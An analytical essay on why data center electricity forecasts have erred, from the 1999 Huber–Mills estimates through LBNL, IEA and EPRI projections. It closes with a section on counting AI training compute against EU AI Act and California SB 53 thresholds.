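Utilities forecast demand partly from the requests that data center developers send them, and these requests add up to far more than developers will build. London Economics International's *Uncertainty and upward bias are inherent in data center electricity demand projections* (2025) explains why. A developer can build a data center in two or three years, but new power plants and transmission lines often take longer. The developer doesn't know which utility will offer the earliest date or the lowest cost, and applying costs little, so it applies to several. It decides whether to sign a contract only after each utility has worked out what upgrades it would need and when it could supply the power. By then, several utilities may have included the same project in their forecasts.

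Koomey told St. John that a developer may approach five or more utilities about a single data center. Grid operators can't easily detect this. Public interest groups told federal regulators that PJM, which runs the grid in much of the eastern United States, has no way to check whether a project in one utility's territory also appears in another's.

Nobody has published a reliable count of the duplicate requests. A former Google engineering director estimated that there were five to ten times as many requests as data centers under construction, and the president of a gas company expected developers to build only 10% of the projects they had announced. These are informed guesses by people with different interests. Koomey (2026), in *Separating fact from fiction in data center electricity forecasts*, is more cautious. He says duplicate and inflated requests may lead to overestimates, but treats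 the size of their effect as an open question.

London Economics tested the total another way, against the supply of chips. It added up the data center forecasts of US grid operators and utilities, and divided the extra power by the power used per AI chip. Equipping all those data centers would take 90% of the AI chips that London Economics expected the world's factories to add from 2025 to 2030. The United States currently accounts for less than half of global demand, and even a 50% share would provide enough chips for only about 56% of the planned growth.

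The Southern Environmental Law Center, an environmental group, commissioned this study. The result also depends on a forecast of chip production, which could turn out too low. But the method is good, because chip supply limits the national total no matter how many grid requests developers file for the same project.

In 2026, the IET's *IEA warns AI data centre electricity use will triple by 2030* reported that 140 proposed data centers in Britain could together require 50 GW, 5 GW more than the country's peak demand. Someone who took this as a forecast would expect peak demand to more than double.

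Such a figure needs at least two discounts, one for projects that developers never build and one for power that finished sites never use. The Texas figure of 49.8% covers only the unused power, because ERCOT measured it at data centers that had opened. If the same figure held for the British proposals, their peak demand would be 25 GW if developers built all of them, and about 12 GW if they built a hypothetical half.

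ERCOT now adjusts the forecasts it receives from utilities. According to the World Resources Institute, an environmental research organization, it accounts for late openings, the time sites take to reach full use, and how much of the previously expected demand has appeared. Some utilities assign each project a probability based on how far it has advanced. London Economics points out that utilities have little experience on which to base these probabilities, because so few large projects have been completed or cancelled.

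A stricter method is to count only developers who have committed money. Microsoft, itself a large customer, urged Georgia's regulators in 2024 to rely mainly on "known, mature projects" with firm commitments when approving near-term plans. Some contracts make data centers pay for 50 to 85% of the capacity they reserve even if they don't use it, which discourages inflated requests. But counting only committed developers can miss real projects at an early stage, and a utility that waits for every contract to be signed may start building too late.

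### A range with the wrong year

People can also quote a projection with the wrong year. LBNL's 2024 report projected that US data centers would use 325 to 580 TWh in 2028, or 6.7 to 12% of the country's electricity. St. John gives the percentages with the correct year, but the World Resources Institute gives the same range for 2030.

Misdating the 2028 projection to 2030 makes the projected growth look slower than it was. Starting from the 192 TWh that LBNL now estimates for 2024, reaching 580 TWh by 2028 takes growth of 32% a year, but reaching it by 2030 takes only 20%. The mistake also makes LBNL's latest stress test, which gives 521 to 843 TWh for 2030, look like a large upward revision, when two more years of growth could explain much of the difference.

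The same web page omits a second label when it cites London Economics for the claim that the United States would need 90% of the world's "semiconductor manufacturing output". London Economics was writing about growth in the supply of AI chips, which are a small part of what the semiconductor industry makes.

### Why planners look at the high end

People who run power grids have good reason to plan for more demand than they expect. As the Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists' *Why data center growth forecasts are essential to mitigating their impact* (2026) puts it, forecasting too much leads to costly overinvestment, while forecasting too little raises the risk of blackouts. If a shortage costs more than an equal surplus, the central estimate is the wrong amount to build. When both costs rise in proportion to the size of the error, the cheapest plan on average covers demand up to this probability:

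cost of a shortage ÷ (cost of a shortage + cost of a surplus)

Suppose being 1 GW short costs three times as much as having 1 GW too many. The planner should build enough to meet demand with a probability of 3 ÷ (3 + 1), or 75%. If the central estimate is 10 GW and is uncertain by a factor of 1.5, the planner should build about 13 GW.

Recent revisions also support taking high scenarios seriously. Rhodium Group, a research firm, agrees that forecasts made from grid requests are too high, but notes that newer estimates tend to exceed older ones. EPRI, for instance, raised its 2030 figures by 55 to 65% from those it published in 2024. Some recent estimates were higher than the highest from a year before, so Rhodium modeled how still higher demand would affect the grid, separately from its middle estimate.

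The 13 GW in the example is a problem only if the planner publishes it without saying that it includes a safety margin. Another agency might then take it for a central estimate and add the same margin again, which would give about 17 GW. Planning for 17 GW would make sense only if a shortage cost about ten times as much as a surplus, which neither agency believes.

The IEA labeled its numbers more clearly in 2025 than it had in early 2024. Its *Energy demand from AI* gives 945 TWh for 2030 as the Base Case. It also has a Lift-Off case for faster growth, a High Efficiency case for better technology and a Headwinds case for slower growth, so anyone who quotes the highest number can also name the case it comes from.

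## Data center electricity forecasts since 1999 and what happened

Forecasts of computers' electricity use go back to the 1990s, so we can now check them against actual use. The famous early forecasts were several times too high, and some later ones were too low.

In May 1999, Forbes published *Dig more coal—the PCs are coming*, by the lawyer Peter Huber and the technology analyst Mark Mills. They estimated that the internet used about 8% of US electricity and that all computers used about 13%. They also thought it reasonable to project that half the grid would power the digital economy within a decade. *Exchanges between Mark Mills and Amory Lovins* (1999) reproduces the article and the emails in which Lovins, an advocate of energy efficiency, disputed it.

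Anders Andrae, a researcher at the network equipment maker Huawei, produced most of the high forecasts of the next decade. In 2013, Corcoran and Andrae projected that information and communication technology would use 6.9% to 12% of the world's electricity in 2017. *On Global Electricity Usage of Communication Technology* (Andrae and Edler, 2015) extended three scenarios (best, expected and worst) to 2030. According to The Electricity Forum's *'Tsunami of data' could consume one fifth of global electricity by 2025*, Andrae also expected the industry's demand to reach 1,200 or even 3,000 TWh by 2025. By contrast, a 2016 LBNL report projected almost no growth in electricity use by US data centers.

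In this table, a ratio above 1 means that the forecast was too high:

| Forecast | Claim | Best later estimate | Ratio |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Huber and Mills, 1999 | The internet uses 290 TWh a year in the US | 36 TWh | 8 |
| Huber and Mills, 1999 | All computers use 13% of US electricity | 3.2% | 4 |
| Huber and Mills, 1999 | The digital economy uses half the US grid within a decade | Data centers alone reached 4.7% in 2024 | Far too high |
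| Corcoran and Andrae, 2013 | Data centers use 558 TWh worldwide in 2017 (middle case) | 205 TWh in 2018 | 2.7 |
| Andrae and Edler, 2015 | Data centers use 2,967 TWh worldwide in 2030 (middle case) | 950 TWh (IEA projection) | 3.1 |
| LBNL, 2016 | Data centers use 73 TWh in the US in 2020 | 76 TWh in 2018, perhaps 106 TWh in 2020 | 0.7 |
| Andrae, about 2017 | The industry uses 1,200 to 3,000 TWh in 2025 | 485 TWh | 2.5 to 6.2 |
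| IEA, early 2024 | Data centers and cryptocurrency use just over 800 TWh worldwide in 2026 | About 730 TWh | 1.1 |

The 106 TWh figure assumes steady growth between LBNL's later estimates for 2018 and 2023. The ratio for Andrae's 2025 forecast assumes that "industry" meant data centers, which fits the starting point of 200 to 300 TWh. None of the later estimates is a meter reading. Several come from LBNL, which was a party to the argument with Mills, so its methods matter.

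### How 295 TWh became 36

Mills had set out the calculation behind the 8% in a longer report, *The Internet Begins with Coal*. For most items, Mills multiplied the number of machines by the power of each and the hours they ran. The total was 295 TWh. At the request of the US Environmental Protection Agency (EPA), Koomey, Kawamoto and colleagues (1999), in *Memo to Skip Laitner of EPA*, went through it item by item:

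| Item | Mills (TWh) | LBNL (TWh) | Ratio | Main cause of the difference |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Mainframes at large internet companies | 72 | 5.5 | 13 | A supercomputer's power used for ordinary mainframes; too much cooling |
| Web servers | 52 | 2.1 | 25 | Websites counted as servers; too much power for each |
| Telephone exchanges | 43 | 4.8 | 9 | Too much power for each building |
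| Office PCs | 44 | 7.2 | 6 | 1,000 W for each PC instead of 200 W; too many hours |
| Home PCs | 31 | 5.0 | 6 | The same |
| Internet routers | 16 | 4.8 | 3 | The largest routers' power used for typical ones |
| Local network routers | 8 | 0.4 | 20 | A large router's power used for small ones; rated power taken for actual draw |
| Manufacturing | 29 | 6.0 | 5 | Too much energy for each computer made |
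| Total | 295 | 36 | 8 | |

The mainframe figure was wrong because Mills used one definition of "mainframe" to count the machines and another to estimate their power use. The count of 33,000 came from an industry data book that classed any computer costing more than $350,000 as a mainframe. Mills assumed that each used 250 kW, half of it for cooling. The remaining 125 kW was close to the 150 kW drawn by LBNL's new supercomputer, one of the most powerful in the world.

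For a typical mainframe, Koomey and colleagues started from an IBM model that Mills had cited. Its rated power was at most 6.4 kW. They halved that to get the actual draw, multiplied by four to allow for attached equipment, and added 50% for cooling:

33,000 × 250 kW × 8,760 hours = 72 TWh

33,000 × 19.2 kW × 8,760 hours = 5.5 TWh

Mills estimated the number of web servers by taking about 70% of the sites reported in an article titled "WWW Hosts 5 Million Web Sites" and counting each as one server. But one server can host dozens of sites. LBNL assumed five sites per server and lowered the estimated power per server from 1.5 kW to 0.3 kW.

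LBNL used a different method to check the estimate of electricity use by telephone exchanges. A contact at a phone company reported that exchanges used about 3.3 kWh per thousand minutes of connection time, and the federal regulator counted 3.6 trillion such minutes in 1997. Multiplying these gives 12 TWh for all exchanges. At the 40% share Mills had assumed, the internet accounted for 4.8 TWh of that.

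Mills defended the 1,000 W figure for a PC by arguing that two errors offset each other. The calculation allowed only 12 hours a week for each PC, but many people left theirs on for 50. A PC that draws 250 W for 50 hours uses 12.5 kWh, about the same as 1,000 W for 12 hours. But Mills was estimating the electricity used by the internet, and for most of those 50 hours the PCs were idle or used for other things. Surveys put time online at between 2 and 12 hours a week, so LBNL used seven.

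The 1,000 W figure had little support. Brian Hayes, in American Scientist's *The Computer and the Dynamo* (2001), followed Mills's footnote to a manufacturer's online tool, which gave 205 W for the PC in question. The rest was an allowance for unidentified equipment elsewhere on the network. Hayes then checked the computers in his home. Their rated power totaled 2,400 W, although the whole house had averaged only 868 W over the previous two years. When he metered them, they drew 150 to 170 W during normal work and averaged 77 W over ten days. That was still 9% of the household's electricity, much more than Hayes had expected.

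Using the wrong machine inflated Mills's estimate more than using rated power did. A typical small router was rated at about 100 W and drew about 50 W, but the calculation used 1,000 W. Using rated power instead of actual draw accounts for a factor of 2, and assuming a large router instead of a small one accounts for a factor of 10. Correcting only the power of each machine, without changing the counts, hours, cooling or manufacturing, would have cut the total from 295 to about 72 TWh. The other corrections halve that figure.

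All eight errors were in the same direction. If they had been independent and equally likely to go either way, the chance that all would be too high or all too low would be 1 in 128. Several came from the same habit of choosing large machines, however, so they were not independent. *Rebuttal to Testimony on 'Kyoto and the Internet'* (Koomey, 2000) called the errors "willful", but their direction alone can't establish that.

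LBNL's estimate of 36 TWh is also rough. It assumed five sites per server and halved rated power, both rules of thumb, and Koomey and colleagues called their numbers preliminary. A fuller LBNL survey in 2000 found that all office and network equipment used 74 TWh, or about 2% of US electricity. According to American Scientist, adding manufacturing and a share of the telephone system brought this to 3.2%, a quarter of the 13% that Huber and Mills had claimed. The fourfold overestimate is better established than the eightfold one because it doesn't depend on how much of a PC's electricity we attribute to the internet.

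Mills defended the estimate before Congress in February 2000 as a "ballpark" figure from "sequential approximation". Mills compared this method, a form of Fermi estimation, to working out the size of a stadium crowd from the hot dogs and soft drinks. As a check, Mills said that companies had installed more than $1 trillion of information technology in three years, all of which needed electricity. Koomey replied that spending was a poor guide to electricity use, because spending on mainframes had risen over the past decade while the electrical power each one used had fallen by more than half.

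Koomey also pointed to total electricity sales, which had grown by 2.6% a year from 1985 to 1995 but by only 2.1% a year since, during the internet boom. This slowdown is weaker evidence than the metering, because growth in other uses of electricity could have slowed. Koomey accepted that settling the matter with national totals would take several more years of data.

### Half of the grid

Huber and Mills gave no calculation for their forecast that half the grid would soon power the digital economy. Koomey, Calwell and colleagues (2002), in *Sorry, Wrong Number*, worked out what the forecast would require. If total US electricity use grew as the government then expected, computers would have to use four and a half times as much electricity in 2010 as in 1999, while all other uses fell by a third. If total use grew faster, at 3.5% a year, digital use would have to rise by 180 TWh every year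 for 11 years, and other uses would still have to fall by more than 15%.

This check takes two minutes, but apparently few people did it. Koomey and colleagues found six news stories, three editorials and five investment bank reports that repeated the numbers with little or no sign that anyone disputed them. About 20 other articles mentioned the dispute, though some gave both sides equal weight. George W. Bush quoted the 8% in a campaign speech. Two publications credited the figure to the Energy Information Administration, whose head had told Congress that Mills's estimate was much too high.

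Some newspapers tried to be balanced by giving a range. The Associated Press wrote that the equipment behind the internet used 1% to 13% of the country's electricity, but the 13% figure covered all computers.

The practical harm is harder to trace, since nobody has published an estimate of how much companies invested because of the forecast. Koomey knew of one large manufacturer of power generators that considered changing its strategy in 2000 because it expected faster demand growth, but it became more cautious after seeing the measurements.

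### How efficiency gains decide a forecast

Huber and Mills calculated that handling 2 megabytes of data on the internet burned about a pound of coal. At that rate, an hour of high-definition film (about 3 gigabytes) would now take 1,500 pounds. Few people would make that mistake today, but forecasters still make a milder version of it when they multiply the growth in data traffic or computing by an old figure for the energy used per unit. Mytton, in *How much energy do data centers use?*, calls this a common error. For network equipment, the method is wrong even in principle, because power depends mainly on the number and speed of the ports and much less on the amount of data passing through them.

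Most forecasters allow for some improvement. If computing grows by a share *g* each year and the energy per unit of computing falls by a share *e*, then:

electricity after n years = electricity now × [(1 + g) × (1 − e)]ⁿ

Masanet, Shehabi and colleagues (2020), in *Recalibrating global data center energy-use estimates*, estimated that the world's data centers used 194 TWh in 2010 and 205 TWh in 2018, a rise of 6%. One of the coauthors, Koomey (2020), in *Our article on changes in data center electricity use*, reports that computing output rose to 6.5 times its 2010 level over the same period, which is growth of about 26% a year. Energy per unit fell by about 20% a year. Here is what the formula gives for 2018 with other rates of improvement:

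| Fall in energy per unit of computing, per year | Electricity use in 2018 |
| --- | --- |
| 0% | 1,260 TWh |
| 5% | 840 TWh |
| 10% | 540 TWh |
| 15% | 340 TWh |
| 20.3% (the actual rate) | 205 TWh |
| 25% | 130 TWh |

A forecaster who knew exactly how much computing would grow but expected efficiency gains of 10% a year would have overestimated electricity use by a factor of 2.6. Electricity use stays flat when *e* equals *g* ÷ (1 + *g*), which is about 21% for growth of 26%, and the actual gains were only slightly smaller. Use rose only from 194 to 205 TWh because large increases in computing and efficiency almost canceled, so a modest error in estimating either one could have led to a forecast of a boom or a decline.

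Andrae and his coauthors in effect assumed something close to the 10% example. Corcoran and Andrae's forecast of 558 TWh for 2017 came from electricity use growing by 14% a year. With computing growing by 26%, that corresponds to efficiency gains of just under 10%. Their whole range, though wide, was too high. Even the lowest scenario, with growth of 7.5%, had data centers using 349 TWh in 2015, far above what Masanet and colleagues estimate for 2018.

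Andrae and Edler made a similar assumption two years later. According to the International Institute of Refrigeration's summary, *Data centres electricity consumption expected to soar by 2030*, they expected efficiency gains to fall short of traffic growth of about 25% a year. Their middle scenario was 2,967 TWh in 2030, or 7.5% of the world's electricity, and their full range was 3 to 13%. That scenario requires growth of 14.6% a year from 194 TWh in 2010. Data traffic actually grew elevenfold from 2010 to 2018, or 35% a year, so overestimated traffic doesn't explain why the forecast was too high. To reach 2,967 TWh by 2030, data center electricity use would have to grow 44% a year from its 2025 level, compared with 17% in 2025.

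Data Center Dynamics looked for the source of the claim that data centers and communications could use 8% or even 20% of the world's electricity by 2030. It traced the claim to Andrae, who also thought the figures were too high and had since lowered them. People still cite the original figures without the revision. In 2024, some were still citing the 2015 paper's worst case of 7,933 TWh.

Data center efficiency improved quickly because of changes that a traffic forecast doesn't capture. Companies moved work from their own server rooms to large cloud facilities, where many users share a machine. The number of servers rose by only 30%, and each one ran about five times as much work. PUE fell by 25%, and the energy needed to store a terabyte fell almost tenfold. AGCI's *March 2020 Research Review* (2020) contrasts this accounting, which starts from the equipment data centers had, with extrapolations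 that showed energy use rising fast.

Masanet and colleagues measured computing by counting "compute instances", virtual machines that share physical hardware. An instance in 2018 may have done more work than one in 2010. If so, efficiency improved by more than 20% a year.

### A review of 258 estimates

David Mytton and Masaō Ashtine reviewed 258 estimates of data center energy use from 46 publications dated 2007 to 2021. They examined the 676 sources behind the estimates and judged the estimates by their evidence. According to Mytton's summary in *Data center energy and AI in 2025*, only Masanet's research group, which includes LBNL researchers, and Borderstep, a German institute, had credible global models.

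Borderstep estimated that data centers used 350 to 500 TWh in 2021, while the IEA, which uses a method like LBNL's, estimated only 240 to 340 TWh for 2022. If Borderstep is right about the level, the forecasts by Andrae and his coauthors were less wrong than the table suggests. They would still be too high, because a path from 194 TWh in 2010 to 2,967 TWh in 2030 passes through about 870 TWh in 2021.

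Even a credible method can produce an inaccurate forecast. The review checked whether estimates rested on good sources but didn't test how well anyone predicted the next decade.

### The forecasts that were too low

LBNL's 2016 projection of about 73 TWh for 2020 was too low, even though LBNL had good equipment data and had been right about Mills. LBNL now estimates that US data centers used 76 TWh in 2018, 176 TWh in 2023 and 192 TWh in 2024. Use grew about 17% a year from 2018 to 2024.

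The 2016 projection extrapolated a past trend, as Andrae's did, but in efficiency instead of growth. Efficiency gains had nearly offset rising demand for years, and the projection assumed they would continue to. Mytton explains in *AI data center energy in 2026* that the trend didn't continue because the largest savings came from moving work out of inefficient server rooms and into modern cloud facilities, which a company can do only once. AI developers start in modern facilities, so they have no similar savings to make. When Berkeley Lab announced its new report in December 2024, it estimated that data center demand had tripled in a decade.

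The 2020 article had a similar weakness, although its authors were more careful. Koomey wrote that known efficiency improvements were enough to keep electricity use roughly constant through the next doubling of computing after 2018, if governments and companies kept pushing for them. At 26% growth a year, computing doubles in three years, so the claim applied only until about 2021. The authors also asked for more data collection, and UC Santa Barbara quotes Masanet as saying that "more efforts are needed to better monitor energy use moving forward".

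If a forecaster in 2018 had kept computing growth at 26% a year but cut efficiency gains to 10%, the formula would have given about 960 TWh for 2030, almost exactly what the IEA now projects. The match is a coincidence, since AI has changed both rates. But if the IEA is right, an efficiency assumption that would have been badly wrong for 2010 to 2018 would have produced a good forecast for 2030.

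In *New perspectives on internet electricity use in 2030*, Andrae argues that other researchers overestimated future power savings and wrongly assumed that chips could keep improving at their past rate forever. This criticism has proved more accurate than Andrae's own numbers.

### LBNL's 2024 and 2026 reports

LBNL's 2024 report projected that data centers would use 325 to 580 TWh in 2028, but gave no central estimate. The 2026 report's reference case for 2028 is 464 TWh, near the middle of that range. But its estimate for 2024, 192 TWh, is at the bottom of the earlier report's range for that year. LBNL now projects that electricity use will grow faster from a lower starting point, by about 25% a year from 2024 to 2028.

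The agreement on 2028 is partly luck. Smith and colleagues changed many of the inputs between the reports:

| Input | Change since the 2024 report | Effect on electricity use |
| --- | --- | --- |
| GPU shipments in 2023 and 2024 | Lower | Down |
| Utilization of inference servers | Lower | Down |
| Custom AI chips | Now included | Up |
| Power of each new AI server | Higher | Up |
| Shipments of all servers in 2028 | 20% higher | Up |

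Changes in both directions left the 2028 total, now 464 TWh, in the middle of the 2024 report's range. Had only the changes in one direction come to light, the report would now look too high or too low. LBNL deserves credit for a range wide enough to allow for changes either way. But it is too early to call the report a success, because 464 TWh is itself a projection.

In the new reference case, data centers use 11.8% of US electricity in 2030. Even LBNL's highest scenario, at 15.3%, is less than a third of the share that Huber and Mills had expected two decades earlier. Smith and colleagues calculate that data centers would still account for a third of the growth in US electricity demand from 2024 to 2030.

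### How far apart the 2030 forecasts are

| Source | US data centers in 2030 | Method |
| --- | --- | --- |
| IEA (2025) | About 430 TWh | Counts equipment, using shipment data from before early 2025 |
| EPRI (2026) | About 390 to 800 TWh | Counts construction projects, with assumptions about how many open and how much power they use |
| LBNL (2026) | 649 TWh (521 to 843) | Counts equipment, using shipment data to late 2025 |

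LBNL's reference case is 1.5 times the IEA's figure, so at least one of them will need a large revision. The newer shipment data support LBNL's figure, but companies order chips only six months to two years ahead, so shipment forecasts for later years are much less certain.

EPRI's range measures something slightly different because it is based on construction projects, which Mytton describes as only a claim on power. Mytton also doubts the highest scenarios, because companies have strong reasons to use electricity more efficiently when it is scarce. That argument was good in 2015 and is weaker now that the easiest savings are gone, but energy per AI task is still falling quickly.

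Estimates of data center electricity use in 2024 are close. The IEA estimates 183 TWh, EPRI 177 to 192 TWh, and LBNL 192 TWh. In 1999, experts disagreed by a factor of four about how much electricity computers were using. Now they disagree by 10% about current use and by a factor of two about use in 2030. Part of the agreement comes from shared methods. The IEA extended LBNL's model to the rest of the world, so a mistake in LBNL's assumptions about idle power or server lifetimes would probably affect both estimates.

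### Who paid for the estimates

The Greening Earth Society, where Mills was science adviser, published *The Internet Begins with Coal*. The Western Fuels Association, a group of electric utilities and coal-mining companies, had created the society, which argued that more carbon dioxide in the air was good for the planet and that the economy would keep needing coal power. A mining association and a coal electricity coalition sponsored the sequel, *The Cloud Begins with Coal* (Mills, 2013). When Mills testified to Congress again in 2025, the disclosure form listed a directorship at Atlas Energy Solutions, which the testimony described as an oil-field services business (Mills, 2025).

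The skeptics had sponsors too. The EPA requested LBNL's 1999 memo and paid for Koomey's rebuttal the following year. The US Department of Energy and two private donors, Leslie and Mac McQuown, supported the 2020 article. Koomey lists AMD, Hewlett Packard, IBM, Intel and Microsoft among past clients, and companies like these benefit when people think computing uses little electricity. But researchers who work on energy efficiency have a reason to want computers to look wasteful, because that makes efficiency matter more.

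Funding is a good reason to check a number carefully, but it doesn't explain all the errors. Huawei had no obvious interest in exaggerating the electricity use of its own industry, and LBNL had none in missing the growth after 2018. The 1999 dispute could be settled because both sides published their assumptions for each item, so a reader with a power meter could test some of them at home.

### What Mills's defenders say

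Mills's supporters have mostly defended the direction of his forecast rather than the 8% figure. *Digital economy increases emissions*, from the Competitive Enterprise Institute (CEI), a free-market think tank where Mills had been a senior fellow, does not settle the dispute over that number but says Mills was right about "the big picture". Lewis (2009) asks in the subtitle of *Mark Mills* whether Mills was a "Prophet in His Own Time".

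The CEI post relies on a 2009 IEA study that projected that the energy used by computers and consumer electronics would double by 2022 and triple by 2030. That study mostly covered household devices worldwide, including televisions and game consoles, so it couldn't confirm an estimate for the US internet. It was also a projection, so it couldn't show that another forecast had been right.

Huber and Mills made a different forecast in 2005, that US electricity use would rise by 20 to 30% in ten years, but it stayed about flat for 15. In a 2025 RealClearWire interview, *'The Bottomless Well' at 20*, Mills blamed the loss of manufacturing to other countries and the unexpectedly quick spread of LED lighting. The loss of manufacturing is a fair excuse for a forecast about computers, since it has nothing to do with them. But by citing LEDs, Mills concedes the critics' main point, because LEDs are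 an efficiency gain that the forecast underestimated.

Mills (2025), in *Testimony of Mark P. Mills*, argues that demand growth has returned to normal and that efficiency encourages people to compute more. Recent data support the first claim. The second is plausible for AI, since people may ask for many more answers if answers become cheaper. But Mills also told Congress that demand has always grown far faster than efficiency. That was not true from 2010 to 2018, when computing grew by 26% a year, only slightly more than the 25.5% that would have kept electricity use flat.

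Huber and Mills proved right about the direction of demand 20 years later, but that would not have helped an investor in 2000. A company that built power plants for the demand they expected by 2009 would have waited until the 2020s for data centers to use even a tenth of that electricity.

Some of the old errors also reappear in the 2025 testimony. Mills states that an hour of online video uses more energy than one person's share of the fuel for a 10-mile bus ride. A bus that gets 6 miles to the gallon burns about 1.7 gallons on that trip, or about 65 kWh, which is 1.3 kWh for each of 50 passengers. The IEA's figure for an hour of video is 0.077 kWh, including the network and the viewer's screen, so even on a full bus Mills's claim is wrong by a factor of about 17.

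### Whether forecasts are still likely to be too high

In 1999, most of the fourfold error in power came from choosing unrepresentative machines. In the 2010s, the largest error came from assuming that efficiency would improve half as fast as it did, which made forecasts about three times too high within a decade. LBNL made the opposite mistake in 2016. Its forecast covered just six years and was only about 30% too low by 2020, but extending its flat trend to 2024 would have given less than half the actual figure.

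Before 2018, the well-known errors were mostly overestimates. Nearly all of them came from Mills and Andrae, who each reused the same assumptions from one forecast to the next, so they are weaker evidence than their number suggests. The sample is also biased, because people remember and quote alarming forecasts more.

People still multiply by rated power, and developers still send several grid requests for one data center, so estimates based on either are probably too high. A model that counts installed chips and uses measured power doesn't have that bias. Its estimate could be too high or too low, depending mainly on chip shipments. Applying the old correction to every forecast would be a mistake. Someone who had learned from Andrae and Edler to divide by three would have cut LBNL's forecast of 73 TWh for 2020 to 24 TWh, less than a third of what US data centers were already using in 2018.

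## Estimating training compute for legal thresholds

Estimates of training compute go wrong in much the same ways as estimates of electricity use, and some have legal consequences. The European Union and California both use the number of operations used to train a model to decide which developers have extra safety duties.

Under the EU AI Act, a general-purpose model that took more than 10²⁵ FLOP to train is presumed to pose "systemic risk". According to the European Commission's *Guidelines on the scope of the obligations for general-purpose AI models* (2025), its developer must then evaluate the model, report serious incidents and keep the model secure. The developer must also notify the Commission within two weeks of the model reaching the threshold or of learning that it will, so notice may be due before training ends. These duties began on 2 August 2025. Under the guidelines, fines can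 begin on 2 August 2026. They can reach 3% of a company's worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. Developers of models that were on the market before August 2025 have until August 2027 to comply.

California's threshold is ten times higher. The state's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act (SB 53) covers models trained with more than 10²⁶ "integer or floating-point operations". The count includes the original training run and any later fine-tuning, reinforcement learning or other material changes, according to Orrick's *California’s Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act* (2025). The law, which took effect in January 2026, requires developers to report critical safety incidents and lets the state's Attorney General seek civil penalties (Morrison Foerster, *California Enacts AI Safety Transparency Regulation*, 2025).

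### Two ways to count operations

Developers can estimate training compute from the model or from the hardware. The first method uses the model's size and the amount of data:

training compute ≈ 6 × parameters × training tokens

For each token, the model does about two operations per parameter, a multiplication and an addition, to make a prediction. Working out how to adjust the parameters takes about four more. Training a model with 400 billion parameters on 17 trillion tokens therefore takes about 4.1 × 10²⁵ operations (FLOP).

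The second method uses the chips:

training compute = chips × seconds × peak speed × MFU

Suppose the developer trained this model on 20,000 H100s for 60 days. An H100 has a dense peak speed of 9.89 × 10¹⁴ FLOP/s for 16-bit numbers, and 60 days is 5.18 million seconds. With an MFU of 40%, the answer is again 4.1 × 10²⁵ FLOP. This puts the model above the EU threshold and well below California's. Here is what happens with some common mistakes:

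| Calculation | Training compute (FLOP) | Above California's threshold? |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Dense peak speed, 40% MFU | 4.1 × 10²⁵ | No |
| Sparse peak speed, 40% MFU | 8.2 × 10²⁵ | No |
| Dense peak speed, no allowance for utilization | 1.0 × 10²⁶ | Yes, just |
| Sparse peak speed, no allowance for utilization | 2.1 × 10²⁶ | Yes |

Uncertainty about the exact MFU matters much less. Over the usual range of 35–45%, the total only varies from 3.6 to 4.6 × 10²⁵.

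In the EU, these mistakes would affect smaller models. Leaving out utilization would put the estimate over the threshold for any model that really took between 4 × 10²⁴ and 10²⁵ FLOP to train. Using the sparse speed as well would do the same for models that took as little as 2 × 10²⁴ FLOP.

The guidelines give the same hardware formula but call the last factor "GPU utilisation". Monitoring tools report a figure with the same name, which can be close to 100%. A developer who used that figure in the formula would overestimate training compute by a factor of about 2.5.

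The right peak speed also depends on the number format. The H100's sparse speed for 16-bit numbers equals its dense speed for 8-bit numbers. That figure is wrong for a 16-bit training run but right for an 8-bit one, if the MFU is also calculated from the 8-bit peak. According to Epoch AI's *Methodology*, most of the largest training runs use 8-bit numbers. The Commission counts every operation equally, whatever its precision.

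### What the model-based formula leaves out

The Commission recommends the factor of 6 only for some large, "dense" language models, which use all their parameters for every token. A mixture-of-experts model uses only some of its parameters for each token. DeepSeek-V3, a Chinese model from 2024, has 671 billion parameters but uses 37 billion per token, and it trained on 14.8 trillion tokens. The formula correctly gives 3.3 × 10²⁴ FLOP, a third of the EU threshold, when it counts only the 37 billion active parameters. Counting all 671 billion by mistake gives 6.0 × 10²⁵ FLOP, six times the threshold.

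"Training tokens" means tokens processed, so repeated data counts each time. One of the Commission's examples is a model with 2.6 billion parameters trained for 164 passes over 61 billion tokens, or about 10 trillion training tokens. Using the dataset size instead would underestimate the compute by a factor of 164.

The formula also omits attention, the step in which a model compares each token with earlier ones. Attention takes more compute as the text gets longer. The guidelines treat this compute as negligible if the model has far more parameters than a twelfth of the number of tokens in its input. A model with a billion parameters passes that test even with an input of 100 million tokens. The guidelines cite a 2020 paper by Kaplan and colleagues for the formula, but that paper's test is stricter because it uses the model's width (how many numbers represent each token) instead of its parameter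 count. For a model with a width of 16,384, attention adds about 4% to the total compute when inputs are 8,192 tokens long, but about 67% when they are 131,072 tokens long.

Synthetic data, which an AI model generates for training, can be a larger omission. Unless the data is publicly accessible, the European Commission counts the computation used to generate it, even for samples the developer discards. If a developer generates 100 samples and trains on the best ten, all 100 count. Generating a token takes about two operations per parameter, so each token kept takes about 20 operations per parameter to generate and 6 to train on, and the formula would count only the 6.

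Reinforcement learning also uses compute that the size of the original dataset doesn't reflect, because the model generates many answers and then learns from their scores. An analyst using the hardware method has to add the chip-hours spent on this stage, with a separate MFU, since generating text one token at a time leaves much of a chip's arithmetic capacity idle.

The same model can have different compute totals under EU and California law. Generating 10 trillion tokens of synthetic data with a 400-billion-parameter model takes 8 × 10²⁴ FLOP, or 80% of the EU threshold. If the developer in the example did this before training, its EU total would rise from 4.1 × 10²⁵ to 4.9 × 10²⁵ FLOP. California's definition mentions fine-tuning and reinforcement learning but not synthetic data, so the developer might not have to count that compute in its California total.

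Some computation that improves a model doesn't count toward the EU threshold. Developers may leave out failed experiments, the training of separate models that score answers, and the training of a "parent" model whose abilities they transfer to a smaller one (distillation). A distilled model could therefore be very capable and still fall below the threshold, even if its developer estimates the compute accurately.

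A company that modifies someone else's model normally becomes responsible as a provider if the modification uses more than a third of the original model's training compute, according to Slaughter and May's *Long-awaited GPAI guidelines published ahead of 2 August deadline*. For the 20,000-chip model, that threshold is 1.4 × 10²⁵ FLOP. If its developer had mistakenly published a training compute of 2.1 × 10²⁶ FLOP, the threshold would appear to be about 7 × 10²⁵ FLOP, which is more than the entire original run used.

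### How much error the Commission allows

Under the European Commission's guidelines, developers in the EU can use any method they judge accurate to within 30% of the figure they report. They must document their assumptions, and a notification should give the estimate to two significant figures. The guidelines aren't binding, but the Commission will base its enforcement on them.

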